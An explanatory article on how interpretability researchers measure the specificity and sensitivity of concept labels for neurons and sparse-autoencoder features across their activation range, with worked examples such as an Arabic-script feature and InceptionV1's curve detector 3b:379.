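# Specificity and sensitivity of a unit's concept label across its activation range

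## What does it mean for a concept label to be specific or sensitive?

A concept label is a short description, in ordinary words, of what one small part of a neural network responds to, such as "Arabic script" or "Monarch butterflies". Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, now attach such labels by the hundred thousand. A label is specific if the concept is present when the part responds, and sensitive if the part responds when the concept is present. People who rely on a label usually want both, but a label can do well on one and badly on the other. Both results depend on how strong a response has to be before it counts.

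### Units and their labels

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. A language model, for instance, processes text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each element of each layer outputs a number at every token. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit as anything inside a network that produces one number per input. That number is the unit's activation, and the unit fires when its activation is above zero. The simplest unit is a neuron, a single element of a layer. In an image network, a unit may be a channel, a small filter that the network applies across the whole picture.

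Neurons can be hard to label because a single neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron in an older vision model responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Such units are called polysemantic, while a unit that responds to one concept is monosemantic. A suspected cause of polysemanticity is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, by giving each concept its own combination of neurons.

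A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small second network meant to undo that mixing by rewriting a layer's activity as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. The SAE computes f = ReLU(Wx + b), where x is the list of numbers the layer outputs, W and b are learned weights, and ReLU replaces every negative value with zero. A second set of weights then rebuilds x from f. Training rewards an accurate rebuild and penalises activity in f, so most entries of f are zero on any given input. Each entry of f is an SAE feature and counts as a unit because it has its own activation. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual share of active features below 1% and typical dictionary sizes between 16,384 and 262,144.

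Few people want to read that many entries by hand. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of the older model GPT-2, and labelling by language model has since become standard. The labeller, human or machine, usually sees only the inputs that activate the unit most. Those inputs are few enough to read, and if they share a pattern, the pattern looks like a good guess at what the unit detects. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes this intuition and then shows how it can mislead. The prompt in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) still gives the labelling model examples of text on which the feature "activates strongly".

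### Two measures, each a curve

Write C for the presence of the concept, a for the unit's activation and t for a threshold. Then

- specificity at t = P(C | a ≥ t), the share of activations at or above t in which the concept is present;
- sensitivity at t = P(a ≥ t | C), the share of the concept's occurrences on which the activation reaches t.

With t set just above zero, these become the specificity and sensitivity of firing as such.

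An invented example gives the arithmetic something to work on. A researcher runs 1,000,000 tokens through a language model and studies one unit with the label "Arabic script". Of the tokens, 1,300 are in Arabic script. The unit fires on 1,000 tokens, and 810 of those are Arabic. (The proportions imitate a real feature that Bricken and colleagues studied.)

| | Arabic | Not Arabic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
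| Unit fires | 810 | 190 | 1,000 |
| Unit silent | 490 | 998,510 | 999,000 |
| Total | 1,300 | 998,700 | 1,000,000 |

Specificity is 810/1,000, or 81%. Sensitivity is 810/1,300, or 62%.

In those two percentages, a barely measurable activation counts the same as the strongest one in the data. Suppose the unit's maximum activation is 15 and we divide the range into three equal bands. We can then calculate specificity both within a band, P(C | t₁ ≤ a < t₂), and across all activations at or above the band's lower edge.

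| Activation | Firings | Arabic | Specificity within the band | Specificity from its lower edge up | Sensitivity from its lower edge up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 15 | 200 | 196 | 98% | 98% | 15% |
| 5 to 10 | 300 | 282 | 94% | 96% | 37% |
| above 0, to 5 | 500 | 332 | 66% | 81% | 62% |

Cumulative specificity is the average specificity of the bands above the threshold, weighted by the number of firings in each. It can therefore be fairly high even when specificity in the weakest band is poor. Here it is 81% for the whole range, although a third of the weak firings have nothing to do with Arabic. Someone who read only the top 200 firings would have seen just four that were unrelated to Arabic.

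As the threshold t rises, sensitivity can only fall or stay the same, because no new tokens pass a higher threshold. Specificity usually rises with t, but it can also fall, because a unit's strongest activations may be on tokens that don't match its label. At t = 0, every token passes, so sensitivity is 100% and specificity equals the base rate, which is the concept's share of the whole dataset (0.13% here).

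Both measures also require a yes-or-no test for the concept, which labels do not always supply. For example, it is unclear whether "years between 2000 and 2003" includes 2003. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, had to decide that it does before they could test such a label. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) has a language model rate whether the concept is absent, partly expressed or clearly expressed in each text, then discards the middle group. The results also depend on whether one counts tokens or sentences. A unit that fires once in every Arabic sentence misses most Arabic tokens but no Arabic sentences, so its sensitivity is low by token and perfect by sentence.

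### What the base rate does

Specificity follows from three other quantities: the sensitivity s, the base rate b, and the false-alarm rate f = P(a ≥ t | not C), which is how often the unit fires when the concept is absent. Of all tokens, a fraction s·b contain the concept and make the unit fire, and a fraction f·(1 − b) make it fire without the concept. Specificity is the first fraction divided by the sum of the two, which is Bayes' rule:

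P(C | a ≥ t) = s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b))

In the example, s = 810/1,300 = 0.623, b = 0.0013, and f = 190/998,700 = 0.00019. The numerator is 0.00081, the other term in the denominator is 0.00019, and the result is 0.81, as before.

The formula shows that specificity depends on how common Arabic is in the dataset, which the raw counts don't reveal. If the same unit, with the same s and f, is run on text in which Arabic is a hundred times as common as in the original data, its specificity rises to 99.8%. If Arabic is ten times rarer than in the original data, specificity falls to about 30%. A specificity figure therefore describes a unit, a label and a dataset together, and it is incomplete if the dataset isn't named.

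In medicine, specificity instead means 1 − f, the share of healthy people whom a test correctly clears. By that measure the Arabic unit scores 998,510/998,700, or 99.98%, even though almost one in five of its firings is wrong. The score is so high because nearly a million tokens are not Arabic, and each one on which the unit doesn't fire counts as correct. If the unit fired wrongly on 1% of them, its medical specificity would still be 99%, but it would have 9,987 false firings and only 810 true ones, so its specificity in the sense used here would be 7.5%. A unit that never fires would score 100% on the medical measure.

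*The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) makes the same point with twenty cases. With ten positives and ten negatives, its toy classifier has a sensitivity of 0.6 and a medical specificity of 0.6, and 60% of its positive calls are right. With five positives and fifteen negatives, both rates stay at 0.6, but only 33% of the positive calls are right. Most concepts worth labeling are far rarer than one case in four, so at the same rates an even smaller share of positive calls would be right.

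Different measures can give very different results for the same unit. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, examined AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, on the 721,536 pictures that it classified correctly. Only 1,241 of these showed Monarch butterflies. Of the 60 pictures that most strongly activated one unit in a late layer, 59 were Monarchs, so specificity at that threshold was 98%, and the unit counted as a Monarch butterfly detector by an earlier study's standard. But those 59 pictures were only 5% of the Monarchs. Gale and colleagues then lowered the threshold to the point that maximises "informedness", which is sensitivity plus medical specificity minus one. The unit scored 0.82 out of 1, even though about 99% of the pictures above that threshold showed something other than a Monarch. The score was high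 because the unit's activation stayed below the threshold for most of the enormous number of pictures without a Monarch.

### Precision and recall

Much of the literature reports precision and recall instead of specificity and sensitivity. Both are standard measures of how well a yes-or-no predictor matches the truth. Precision is the share of the predictor's positive calls that are right, and recall is the share of actual positives that it finds. Interpretability researchers differ on which thing is the predictor and which is the truth, so the two terms are ambiguous until that is specified.

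One convention treats the unit as a detector of the concept. The unit's firing is the prediction and the concept's presence is the ground truth, so specificity means precision and sensitivity means recall. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) scores SAE features this way on synthetic data with known contents, and *A is for Absorption* (2024) does the same for features that should recognise a word's first letter. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) uses the same convention when it warns that a neuron with high recall for its label may have low precision.

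The other convention treats the label as a predictor of the unit. The presence of the concept is the prediction and the unit's firing is the ground truth, so the two terms swap meanings. This convention is common in work on scoring labels, because the aim there is to measure the quality of the label. Huang and colleagues use it, as do Oikarinen and colleagues, who note that the choice is arbitrary and has led to conflicting definitions in the field.

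| Term used here | Meaning | In the Arabic example | Unit as detector | Label as predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Share of firings in which the concept is present | 81% | precision | recall |
| Sensitivity | Share of the concept's occurrences on which the unit fires | 62% | recall | precision |

Huang and colleagues tested 300 GPT-2 XL neurons whose labels had scored well in OpenAI's own evaluation, and reported a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. This means that the neurons fired on 64% of the inputs that fit their labels, and that half of their firings fell outside the labels. A reader used to the detector convention would misread the recall figure as meaning that the neurons miss half of their concept. Likewise, when *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) warns that overly broad labels have good recall and poor precision, it means that such labels cover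 the unit's firings well but also cover many inputs on which the unit does not fire.

Even "sensitivity" and "specificity" have different meanings in different papers. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, find that labels drawn from the strongest activations have higher specificity and lower sensitivity than labels drawn from the whole range. They define a label's sensitivity as the share of activating texts that a reader given the label can pick out, which is close to specificity as defined here. Their specificity is the share of non-activating texts that the same reader correctly rejects. The "false alarm" percentages that Gale and colleagues quote for the butterfly unit are shares of the pictures above the threshold, although their methods section defines the term as a share of all pictures without the concept.

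### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

Oikarinen and colleagues give a small example. Six pictures show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a unit fires on the first three. The right label is "pet". The results for four candidate labels follow, with the names of the measures translated.

| Label | Specificity | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 67% | 100% |
| cat | 33% | 100% |
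| pet | 100% | 100% |
| animal | 100% | 50% |

Suppose a unit fires on every dog but also on cats. The label "dog" is too narrow for this unit, and the responses to cats lower the label's specificity. The label "animal" covers everything that makes the unit fire, but it is too broad. The unit doesn't fire on half of the animals, which lowers the label's sensitivity.

This differs from the everyday sense of the word, in which a specific label is a narrow one. Here, a vague label tends to score high on specificity. The label "text" would have a specificity of 100% for every unit in a language model but would be uninformative about all of them. Similarly, "animal" is true of all six pictures, so its base rate is 100%, and a unit firing at random would also have scored 100%. A scoring method that uses only firings therefore cannot distinguish "pet" from "animal".

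The sensitivity of an over-broad label depends on which instances of the concept the test contains. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is labeled "year 2000 and 2001". Its label has a sensitivity of 50% if the test uses the two years equally often, but 90% if the test uses ordinary text in which "2000" appears nine times as often as "2001".

### Whose error is it?

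A low score may be due to the label or the unit, and one way to check is to look for a better label. Puri and colleagues show an SAE feature that was labeled "belt" but responds to the idiom of having something "under one's belt". Passages about leather belts do not activate it. Adding the idiom to the label removes the mismatch, so the problem was an overly broad label rather than the feature itself.

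Polysemantic units are harder to judge. Oikarinen and colleagues treat them as a case of the narrow label, because the unit fires on any of several concepts and the label names only one. On this view, the neuron that fires on citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean just needs a longer label that lists all four, and Puri and colleagues would accept that list as a correct description. This is reasonable if the aim is to predict when the neuron fires. But the neuron is not what someone looking for the place where the model handles Korean hoped to find, even if the list describes it accurately.

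Sometimes no better label exists. Kim and colleagues describe pairs of features that split mathematical terms with no discernible pattern. Each feature looks monosemantic when examined alone, and the label "mathematics" is true whenever either fires. But neither fires on the other's terms, and no narrower concept picks out the terms it does fire on. They attribute this problem to the SAE, along with features whose activating texts have no common pattern at all. When the texts do share something, such as a prefix or topic, and the label leaves it out, they attribute the problem to the labeller.

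The ambiguity is worse for SAE features than for neurons. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) point out in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* that a neuron is part of the model itself, so a mismatch between neuron and label counts against the label. An SAE feature is a learned approximation and may be a poor one. Suppose a feature labeled "harmful requests" doesn't activate on some harmful requests. The feature may represent a narrower class of request that the label should have named, or it may fail to activate on some requests of the kind that usually activates it. To separate these possibilities, Tian and colleagues test the feature without using its label. They have a language model write new texts that resemble the feature's activating examples, then count how often the feature activates on them.

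## How is a unit's whole activation range plotted and sampled?

In the invented Arabic example, three bands were enough to show that the unit's weak firings fit the label less well than its strong ones. Researchers usually make this comparison with many narrow bands and plot the results. The same unit can look well or badly labelled depending on the type of plot, because different types give different weights to the weak firings. The main types appeared together in a 2020 study of a neuron that detects curves, and later work on language models adopted them.

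### Building an activation density plot

An activation density plot is a histogram of one unit's activations. To build one:

1. Run the network over a large dataset and record the unit's activation on every input. Bricken and colleagues used 100 million tokens for theirs, ten from each passage.
2. Set the zeros aside, but keep a count of them.
3. Divide the range from zero to the unit's maximum into bins of equal width, and count the firings in each.
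4. Divide each count by the total number of firings times the bin width. The bars then have a total area of 1, so units that fire at different rates can share a plot. Raw counts give the same shape.
5. Put the vertical axis on a log scale.
6. Colour each bar by whether the concept is present.

The plot uses a log scale for counts because weak firings usually far outnumber strong ones. In an invented example, a unit's activations run from 0 to 10, and bands centred on 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 hold 10,000, 1,000, 100, 10 and 1 firings. If the tallest bar is 10 centimetres high on an ordinary axis, the bar at 5 is one millimetre high and the bar at 9 is a hundredth of a millimetre. On a log axis, the bars descend in equal steps because each tenfold drop takes up the same height.

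The log scale distorts the proportions of the colours in each bar. Suppose the concept is present in 1,000 of the 10,000 weakest firings, which is 10%. On a log axis that starts at 1, the bar is four steps high, with each step a factor of ten. If the concept's colour is at the bottom, it fills three of the four steps, so the concept appears to be present in three-quarters of the firings. If its colour is on top, it fills only about 1% of the height. A reader therefore needs to know the stacking order as well as the scale. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) state in their caption that red, for firings without the concept, is stacked on top of blue.

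Step 6 also requires deciding whether the concept is present at every firing, which nobody can do by hand for millions of tokens. Bricken and colleagues used an automated test, or proxy, instead. For each string s they estimated log(P(s | concept) / P(s)), which is high when the string is much more likely in, say, Arabic text than in the data as a whole. Their proxy for DNA treats a sequence as random letters drawn from A, T, C and G. A space between two triplets, as in "TGG AGT", is enough to make real DNA fail the test, so the plot gives a correct firing there the same colour as a false one. Bricken and colleagues found such cases by reading examples where the feature and the proxy disagreed.

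Most concepts have no such proxy. For features such as "transit infrastructure", *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used the language model Claude 3 Opus to rate about 1,000 activations of each feature against a written scale. This makes abstract labels testable, but the colours depend on a second model's ratings.

One can also draw a separate density curve for each concept instead of colouring one histogram. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, turn the gap between such curves into a score based on the Jensen–Shannon measure, which is zero when two distributions are identical and largest when they don't overlap. Each curve shows P(a | C), the distribution of activations given the concept, and has an area of 1 however common the concept is, so the curves don't show base rates. If the wrong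 concept is much more common, most of the unit's firings can come from it even when the two curves are far apart.

### Shares within bands and expected value

The share plot makes the colours easier to compare by stretching every bar to 100%, so the height of the concept's colour is the specificity within that band. Suppose the concept is present in 10%, 50%, 90%, 100% and 100% of the examples in the invented unit's five bands, from weakest to strongest. Its share plot rises steeply and then stays at 100%, which looks like a good label with some noise at the low end.

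The share plot doesn't show how many firings each bar is based on. Here the first bar is based on 10,000 firings, and the last two are based on 11 combined. If a band has only one firing, its bar can only show 0% or 100%.

A related plot puts a score for the label or the unit on the vertical axis instead of the concept's share. *Scaling Monosemanticity* plots how often each rating occurs at each activation level (the plot for its Golden Gate Bridge feature has since been disputed). *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) plots accuracy from the highest activations to the lowest, splitting the results into five groups by accuracy. Accuracy barely falls in the most accurate group but drops more sharply in the others, so a single curve for all five would overstate the best group's decline.

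The expected value plot goes back to the histogram and multiplies each bar by the activation it stands for. The height at activation a is a·p(a), where p(a) is the density, and the bars add up to the unit's average activation. The share of that total that comes with the concept is

Σ a·p(a)·P(C | a) / Σ a·p(a)

For the invented unit, treat every firing as if it had the activation at the centre of its band.

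| Band centre | Firings | With the concept | Share | Summed activation | Of which with the concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 500 | 50% | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| 5 | 100 | 90 | 90% | 500 | 450 |
| 7 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 70 | 70 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 9 | 9 |
| Total | 11,111 | 1,601 | | 13,579 | 3,029 |

There are now three candidates for "the" specificity of this unit:

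- Per firing, it is 1,601/11,111, or 14%. This is the chance that the concept is present, given only that the unit has fired. Someone who wants to use the unit as an alarm, with any activation above zero setting it off, should look at this figure.
- Weighted by activation, it is 3,029/13,579, or 22%. This is the part of the unit's total output that comes with the concept, which matters to someone asking what the unit mostly passes on to the rest of the network.
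- Averaged over the five bands, it is 70%. This is the specificity at a level picked at random from the range. It summarises how far down the label holds, but it isn't the chance of anything that happens in the data.

None of the three is a mistake, but a reader who takes a paper's reported 70% for the first figure will get a very different picture of the unit from the one the paper describes.

Weighting by activation also puts only a little emphasis on the strongest firings. If the density of firings falls off exponentially with activation, as it does for some real neurons, then 63% of firings are below the mean firing strength, and they supply 26% of the total activation. Firings at more than five times the mean make up 0.7% of firings and supply 4% of the total. So the expected value plot mostly describes middling activations, and a unit can do well on it even if a few of its strongest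 responses don't fit its label.

The argument for the weighting is that a larger activation has a larger effect on what the network does next. Bricken and colleagues consider this argument strong for their one-layer model, where a feature acts on the output almost linearly, but weaker for deeper models. A histogram can't show whether weak activations matter causally, which has to be tested by experiment. Bricken and colleagues used the plot to show that most of a feature's activation occurred when its concept was present, despite many false firings at weak activations. Kissane and colleagues did the same for a feature that fires when a word that was followed by "board" earlier in the text appears again, such as "black" in a text that has already used "blackboard".

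An expected value plot cannot show how often a unit misses its concept, however the plot is coloured. An activation of zero contributes zero to the plot, so instances of the concept on which the unit does not activate do not appear. A unit that activates on every instance and one that activates on a tenth of them would have the same plot if their activations had the same distribution and the same mix of colours.

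### The curve detector 3b:379

The 2020 study addressed a dispute over whether units in image networks respond to anything people would recognise. It examined curve detectors in InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier, because curves are easy to draw artificially and the neurons are only a few layers from the input. The experiments that needed manual work concentrated on one neuron, 3b:379. It is one of ten curve detectors in its layer and responds most strongly to curves of one orientation.

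The first plot shows how often the neuron took each value. It uses the value before ReLU sets negatives to zero, because this also shows how close the neuron came to firing when it didn't fire. The average value was about −200, and the neuron fired in 11% of cases. On a log axis, the firing part of the distribution followed an exponential.

Next, the researchers arranged random images in order of activation. The strongest activations came from curves that resembled the neuron's ideal stimulus. Weak positive activations came from curves that were too flat or turned slightly the wrong way. Activations around zero came mostly from straight lines, and the most negative came from curves turned more than 45 degrees from the preferred orientation. This suggests that the weak activations are related to curves. But someone who knows the activations can easily see what the theory predicts, so the researchers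 repeated the exercise blind.

One of them sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. The sample held a fixed number of images from each band of 100 units of activation, so strong firings were as well represented as weak ones. There were four groups:

- curves, with an orientation close to the preferred one and reaching across most of the image;
- imperfect curves, which had at least one significant defect;
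- unrelated images, without a curve;
- opposing curves, more than 45 degrees off.

The groups separated cleanly by activation in a share plot. When the neuron fired strongly, the image reliably contained a curve.

Applying these shares to the density of the whole dataset made strong firings vanish from the plot because they were so rare. Most of the images that counted as curves also seemed to lie where the neuron fired weakly or not at all. Silent cases outnumber strong firings by orders of magnitude, so even a small proportion of curves among them amounts to more curves than there are among all the strong firings.

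For this reason the authors gave no precision-recall curve, which would have plotted specificity against sensitivity at every threshold. Sensitivity would have depended almost entirely on the silent and weak cases, where labelling errors could outnumber the real curves. Suppose that strong firings on clear curves make up 0.1% of all images, and that the labeller wrongly sees a curve in 1% of the images on which the neuron is silent, which are 89% of the total. Those mistakes would make up 0.89% of all images, so measured sensitivity would be about 10% even if the neuron never missed a real curve.

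So the authors used expected value, to which cases where the neuron doesn't activate contribute nothing. Curves and imperfect curves together accounted for 55% of the expected value. The authors called this measure conservative, partly because some later layers pass on only the highest value in a neighbourhood, which gives strong activations more influence than their size alone would. They attributed the other 45% to labelling errors and to noisy images that made the neuron misfire.

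They had some evidence for the labelling errors. The neuron's value before ReLU is a weighted sum of the activations in the previous layer, so multiplying each activation by its weight gives its exact contribution to the neuron's value on a given image. This calculation is called attribution. When they visualised the attributions, they could see a faint curve in many images that the labeller had put in neither curve group. After hundreds of images, the labeller had begun to see afterimages and could no longer tell subtle curves from illusions.

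That suggests 55% is too low, but the paper reports "many" such images without giving a number, so we can't calculate a corrected figure. Attribution is also stronger evidence of why the neuron fired than of whether the label is true. A trace of an arc in a patch of texture may be enough to excite the neuron, but a person may still reasonably decline to call it a curve.

The colours in the plots show only that a concept is present when the unit fires, not that it causes the firing, and attribution helped with this problem. Many of the images that activate 3b:379 most strongly show clocks, so a plot coloured by "clock" might also have looked reasonably good at the top of the range. The attribution pictures showed that the curved edges caused the firing.

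*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) later found that the curve neurons in the same network all draw on one continuous representation of a curve's orientation, with each neuron responding to a narrow range of it. On this account, a weak response to a curve at a slightly wrong angle comes from the edge of the neuron's range and doesn't indicate a second meaning. But the labeller then chooses where on a continuum to separate curves from imperfect curves, and the 55% depends on counting both as correct.

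### Equal-width intervals or equal-count quantiles

Researchers who read examples instead of running a proxy have to choose which firings to read. The curve study sampled equally from activation bands of equal width, and several later studies do the same. Bricken and colleagues divided the range from zero to the maximum into 11 intervals, and an annotator separately scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, used ten intervals, expressly to avoid being misled by the top examples. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, generated images for points along combinations of neurons. They compared ways of choosing the points and found even spacing the most informative.

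The alternative is to sort the firings by strength and divide them into activation quantiles, each with the same number of firings. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) does this to test features of transcoders, which are closely related to SAEs. A language model gets ten excerpts for each of two features and has to decide which feature a further excerpt belongs to. In one version of the test, the ten excerpts are the feature's strongest. In the other, the experimenters split all the feature's stored excerpts into ten equal-count buckets and draw one from each, so that the model gets contexts "from across the activation range".

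How much of the range that covers depends on the distribution. The invented unit has 11,111 firings, so each of ten buckets holds about 1,111, and nine of the ten lie entirely within the weakest band. One draw from each bucket gives nine firings with an activation near 1 and one from somewhere above. That last one comes from the band at 3 nine times out of ten. A reader of this sample would probably never see the range in which the label is at least 90% correct. (*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* sorts whole excerpts by their strongest token, which softens the effect, because a strong token lifts its excerpt however many weak ones surround it.)

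Interval sampling instead over-represents bands with few firings. Drawing two firings from each of the five bands, or one if a band has only one, gives a sample of nine, five of which come from bands that hold 1% of all firings. This helps find a second meaning halfway up the range, which a random sample would almost certainly miss, but it poorly represents what the unit does most of the time.

An average over intervals can also depend heavily on a single firing. The one firing at 9 counts as much as the 10,000 firings at 1. If it had not matched the label, the average would drop from 70% to 50%, while the other two figures would barely change. The average also depends on the size of the dataset. With ten times as much data and the same pattern, one firing would probably turn up near 11. If it matched, the average over six bands would be 75%, and the unit would seem to have improved even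 though it hadn't changed. Quantiles avoid this problem because every bucket holds the same number of firings, so their average equals the specificity per firing, 14%.

One can sample by interval to examine every activation level properly, then weight each interval by its share of the firings to estimate specificity over all of them. For the invented unit, 90% of the firings at a specificity of 10%, plus 9% at 50%, plus the small remainder, gives the same 14% as before. The curve study applied this correction to its density plot.

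Bricken and colleagues also tried to extend the correction to zero activations. They had Claude predict a feature's activations from its label, on a mixture of interval samples and random text. To undo the bias of the mixture, they gave random text a weight of 1 and each interval sample a weight equal to the feature's overall firing rate times the interval's share of the firings. Their features typically fire on between one token in a thousand and one in a million, so nearly all the weight went to random text on which the feature was silent. A label could then score well if Claude predicted zero almost everywhere, and even a small rate of false positives lowered its score sharply. Many features ended up with scores close to zero. Neurons' scores were less affected. On average, 54% of their activations in the random examples were zero, compared with 88% for the features, so the random text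 still tested the neurons' labels.

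## Does firing imply the concept at weak and middling activations?

When the curve detector fired strongly, a curve was reliably present, but when it fired weakly, there often wasn't one. Researchers have since found the same pattern in SAE features, beginning with two Anthropic studies in 2023 and 2024. Features differ greatly in how far down the activation range their labels hold. Some fit their labels even at their weakest firings, while a feature labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" may fit its label in fewer than one firing in ten.

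### An Arabic script feature

The best-measured case is the feature that the invented Arabic example was based on. Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE with 4,096 features on a one-layer language model, and one of these features fires on Arabic, Farsi, Urdu and other text in the Arabic script. Their proxy for the concept was the log-likelihood ratio introduced earlier, log(P(s | Arabic) / P(s)).

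For a script, this ratio reduces to something simple. By Bayes' rule, P(s | Arabic) equals P(Arabic | s)·P(s) / P(Arabic), so P(s) cancels and leaves

log(P(Arabic | s) / P(Arabic))

The Unicode standard keeps each script's characters in known blocks, so a program can tell whether a string is entirely Arabic. If it is, Bricken and colleagues set P(Arabic | s) to 1. Dividing that by the base rate of 0.0013 gives about 770, which has a natural logarithm of 6.6. If the string contains any other character, they set P(Arabic | s) to 10⁻¹⁰, and the logarithm drops to −16. Some tokens hold only a fragment of a character, which several scripts may share. For these, they sampled real occurrences and set P(Arabic | s) to the share that came from Arabic text. Each token gets the highest score of any string that ends with it, so an Arabic word can score high even if English text comes just before it.

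Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. That share is 25% when the feature is barely active and 98% when its activation is above 5. The other columns in this table follow from those figures by Bayes' rule, assuming the feature's firing rates on Arabic and on other text stay the same when the mix of text changes.

| Activation | Specificity | Multiple of the base rate | If Arabic were ten times rarer | If Arabic were ten times more common |
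|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barely active | 25% | 190 | 3% | 77% |
| Any firing | 81% | 620 | 30% | 98% |
| Above 5 | 98% | 750 | 83% | 99.8% |

A token that barely activates the feature is 190 times as likely to be Arabic as a random token, so even a weak firing is strong evidence of Arabic. But Arabic is so rare that the label is wrong for three out of four of these firings. The label's accuracy also depends far more on the dataset for the weakest firings than for the strongest. If Arabic were ten times rarer, a firing above 5 would still usually mean Arabic, but a barely measurable one almost never would.

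The neuron with the most similar activity to this feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic makes up only a small fraction of its activation density plot. So the feature is much more specific to Arabic than that neuron, even counting the feature's weak activations.

Bricken and colleagues also trained a second model on the same data from a different random starting point, and its SAE produced an Arabic feature too. The two features' activations correlated at 0.91, but the second feature was more specific at activations between 0 and 1. This suggests that the poor fit at the bottom of the range can vary between training runs and isn't a fixed property of Arabic script as a concept.

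### When the proxy is wrong

The DNA feature, which fires on long strings of the letters A, T, C and G, looks worse than the Arabic one in the lower part of its range, but most of the apparent errors came from the proxy. Bricken and colleagues applied the proxy only to groups of at least two tokens, because a token such as "CAT" also occurs in ordinary text.

All ten random examples with an activation above 6 were DNA sequences. This is limited evidence, since a feature with a true specificity of 75% in that range would still get ten out of ten about once in 18 tries. At lower activations, the proxy classified many of the firings as not DNA. Bricken and colleagues read examples from four activation levels, including zero. In all but two of the cases where the feature and the proxy disagreed, the feature was right, and the text was DNA in a form the proxy didn't cover, such as the spaced triplets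 mentioned earlier.

One disagreement is about how to word the label. In the string "5'-TCT", the feature fires on the punctuation before the first base. The "5'-" is a standard way to mark one end of a DNA strand, so a DNA sequence should come next, and switching the feature off made the model worse at predicting it. The firing is an error under the label "DNA sequence" but correct under "DNA sequence, or the point where one is about to begin".

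The Hebrew feature sometimes fires strongly on tokens that its proxy doesn't count as Hebrew, but many of these are spaces and punctuation within Hebrew text, which Unicode doesn't assign to the Hebrew block. Its weak firings on other languages with their own scripts are real errors. The Arabic proxy also counts shared punctuation as non-Arabic, so the 25% figure may be somewhat too low.

A proxy can also accept text that isn't an example of the concept. Base64 is a way of writing binary data in letters, digits, "+" and "/", so every ordinary English word is made of permitted characters. The likelihood ratio, P(s | base64) / P(s), is meant to exclude such words. Bricken and colleagues give each permitted character a probability of 1/64, and estimate P(s) by multiplying together the frequencies of the tokens in the string s. For any eight-letter string, P(s | base64) is 64⁻⁸, or 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁵.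 If the string is a jumble of four tokens, each with a frequency of one in 10,000, then P(s) is 10⁻¹⁶ and the ratio is 36, so the string counts as base64. A common word that forms a single token with the same frequency has a P(s) of 10⁻⁴ and a ratio of only 3.6 × 10⁻¹¹, so it doesn't count.

Bricken and colleagues judged the base64 feature quite specific from its coloured density plot and random examples at each activation level. Hexadecimal strings, which use only the digits and the letters A to F, also pass the base64 test because they are improbable as ordinary text. If the feature fired on them, the plot would count those firings as correct. In practice another feature responds to hexadecimal, so the error mostly affects the measured sensitivity.

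All four features were easy cases, chosen because a program can recognise the concept, and single-token features are easier still. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham and colleagues counted which tokens activated a feature in each part of its range. They found features that fire only on apostrophes, only on full stops or only on the word "the". The apostrophe feature fires on nothing else at any strength, whereas the single dimension of the model's internal activity that best represents apostrophes carries different information at different strengths. But counting tokens only works for features that respond to a handful of them, and most features don't.

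### Rating 412 activation intervals

To examine more typical features, Bricken and colleagues had co-author Adam Jermyn rate a sample of features and neurons blind. They no longer trusted their earlier habit of looking mainly at top examples, since many neurons that look monosemantic there turn out to be polysemantic at lower activations. For each unit, Jermyn formed one interpretation from the whole range of activations and from the tokens the unit makes the model more likely to predict next. He then scored individual activation intervals against that interpretation.

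| What the annotator rated | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0 to 3 |
| How well the activating tokens fit it | 0 to 5 |
| How well the unit's effects on the next token fit it | 0 to 3 |
| If some effects didn't fit, whether they differed clearly in size from those that did | 0 or 1 |
| How narrow the interpretation is | 0 to 3 |

The maximum score is 14, because a unit with full marks for its effects on the next token can't earn the extra point for separating good effects from bad. The median score was 12 for feature intervals and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 means the annotator couldn't form a hypothesis about the neuron. Bricken and colleagues subjectively judged anything above 8 to be quite interpretable.

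The interpretations fitted stronger intervals better than weaker ones, so the decline isn't confined to features with convenient proxies. The scores can't be converted into specificity, though, because only the five points for activating tokens measure how well the firings fit the label. The other items can contribute at most nine points, so a score of 12 includes at least three of those five, but not necessarily more. The median also counts each interval equally, so it describes the typical level of activation rather than the typical firing.

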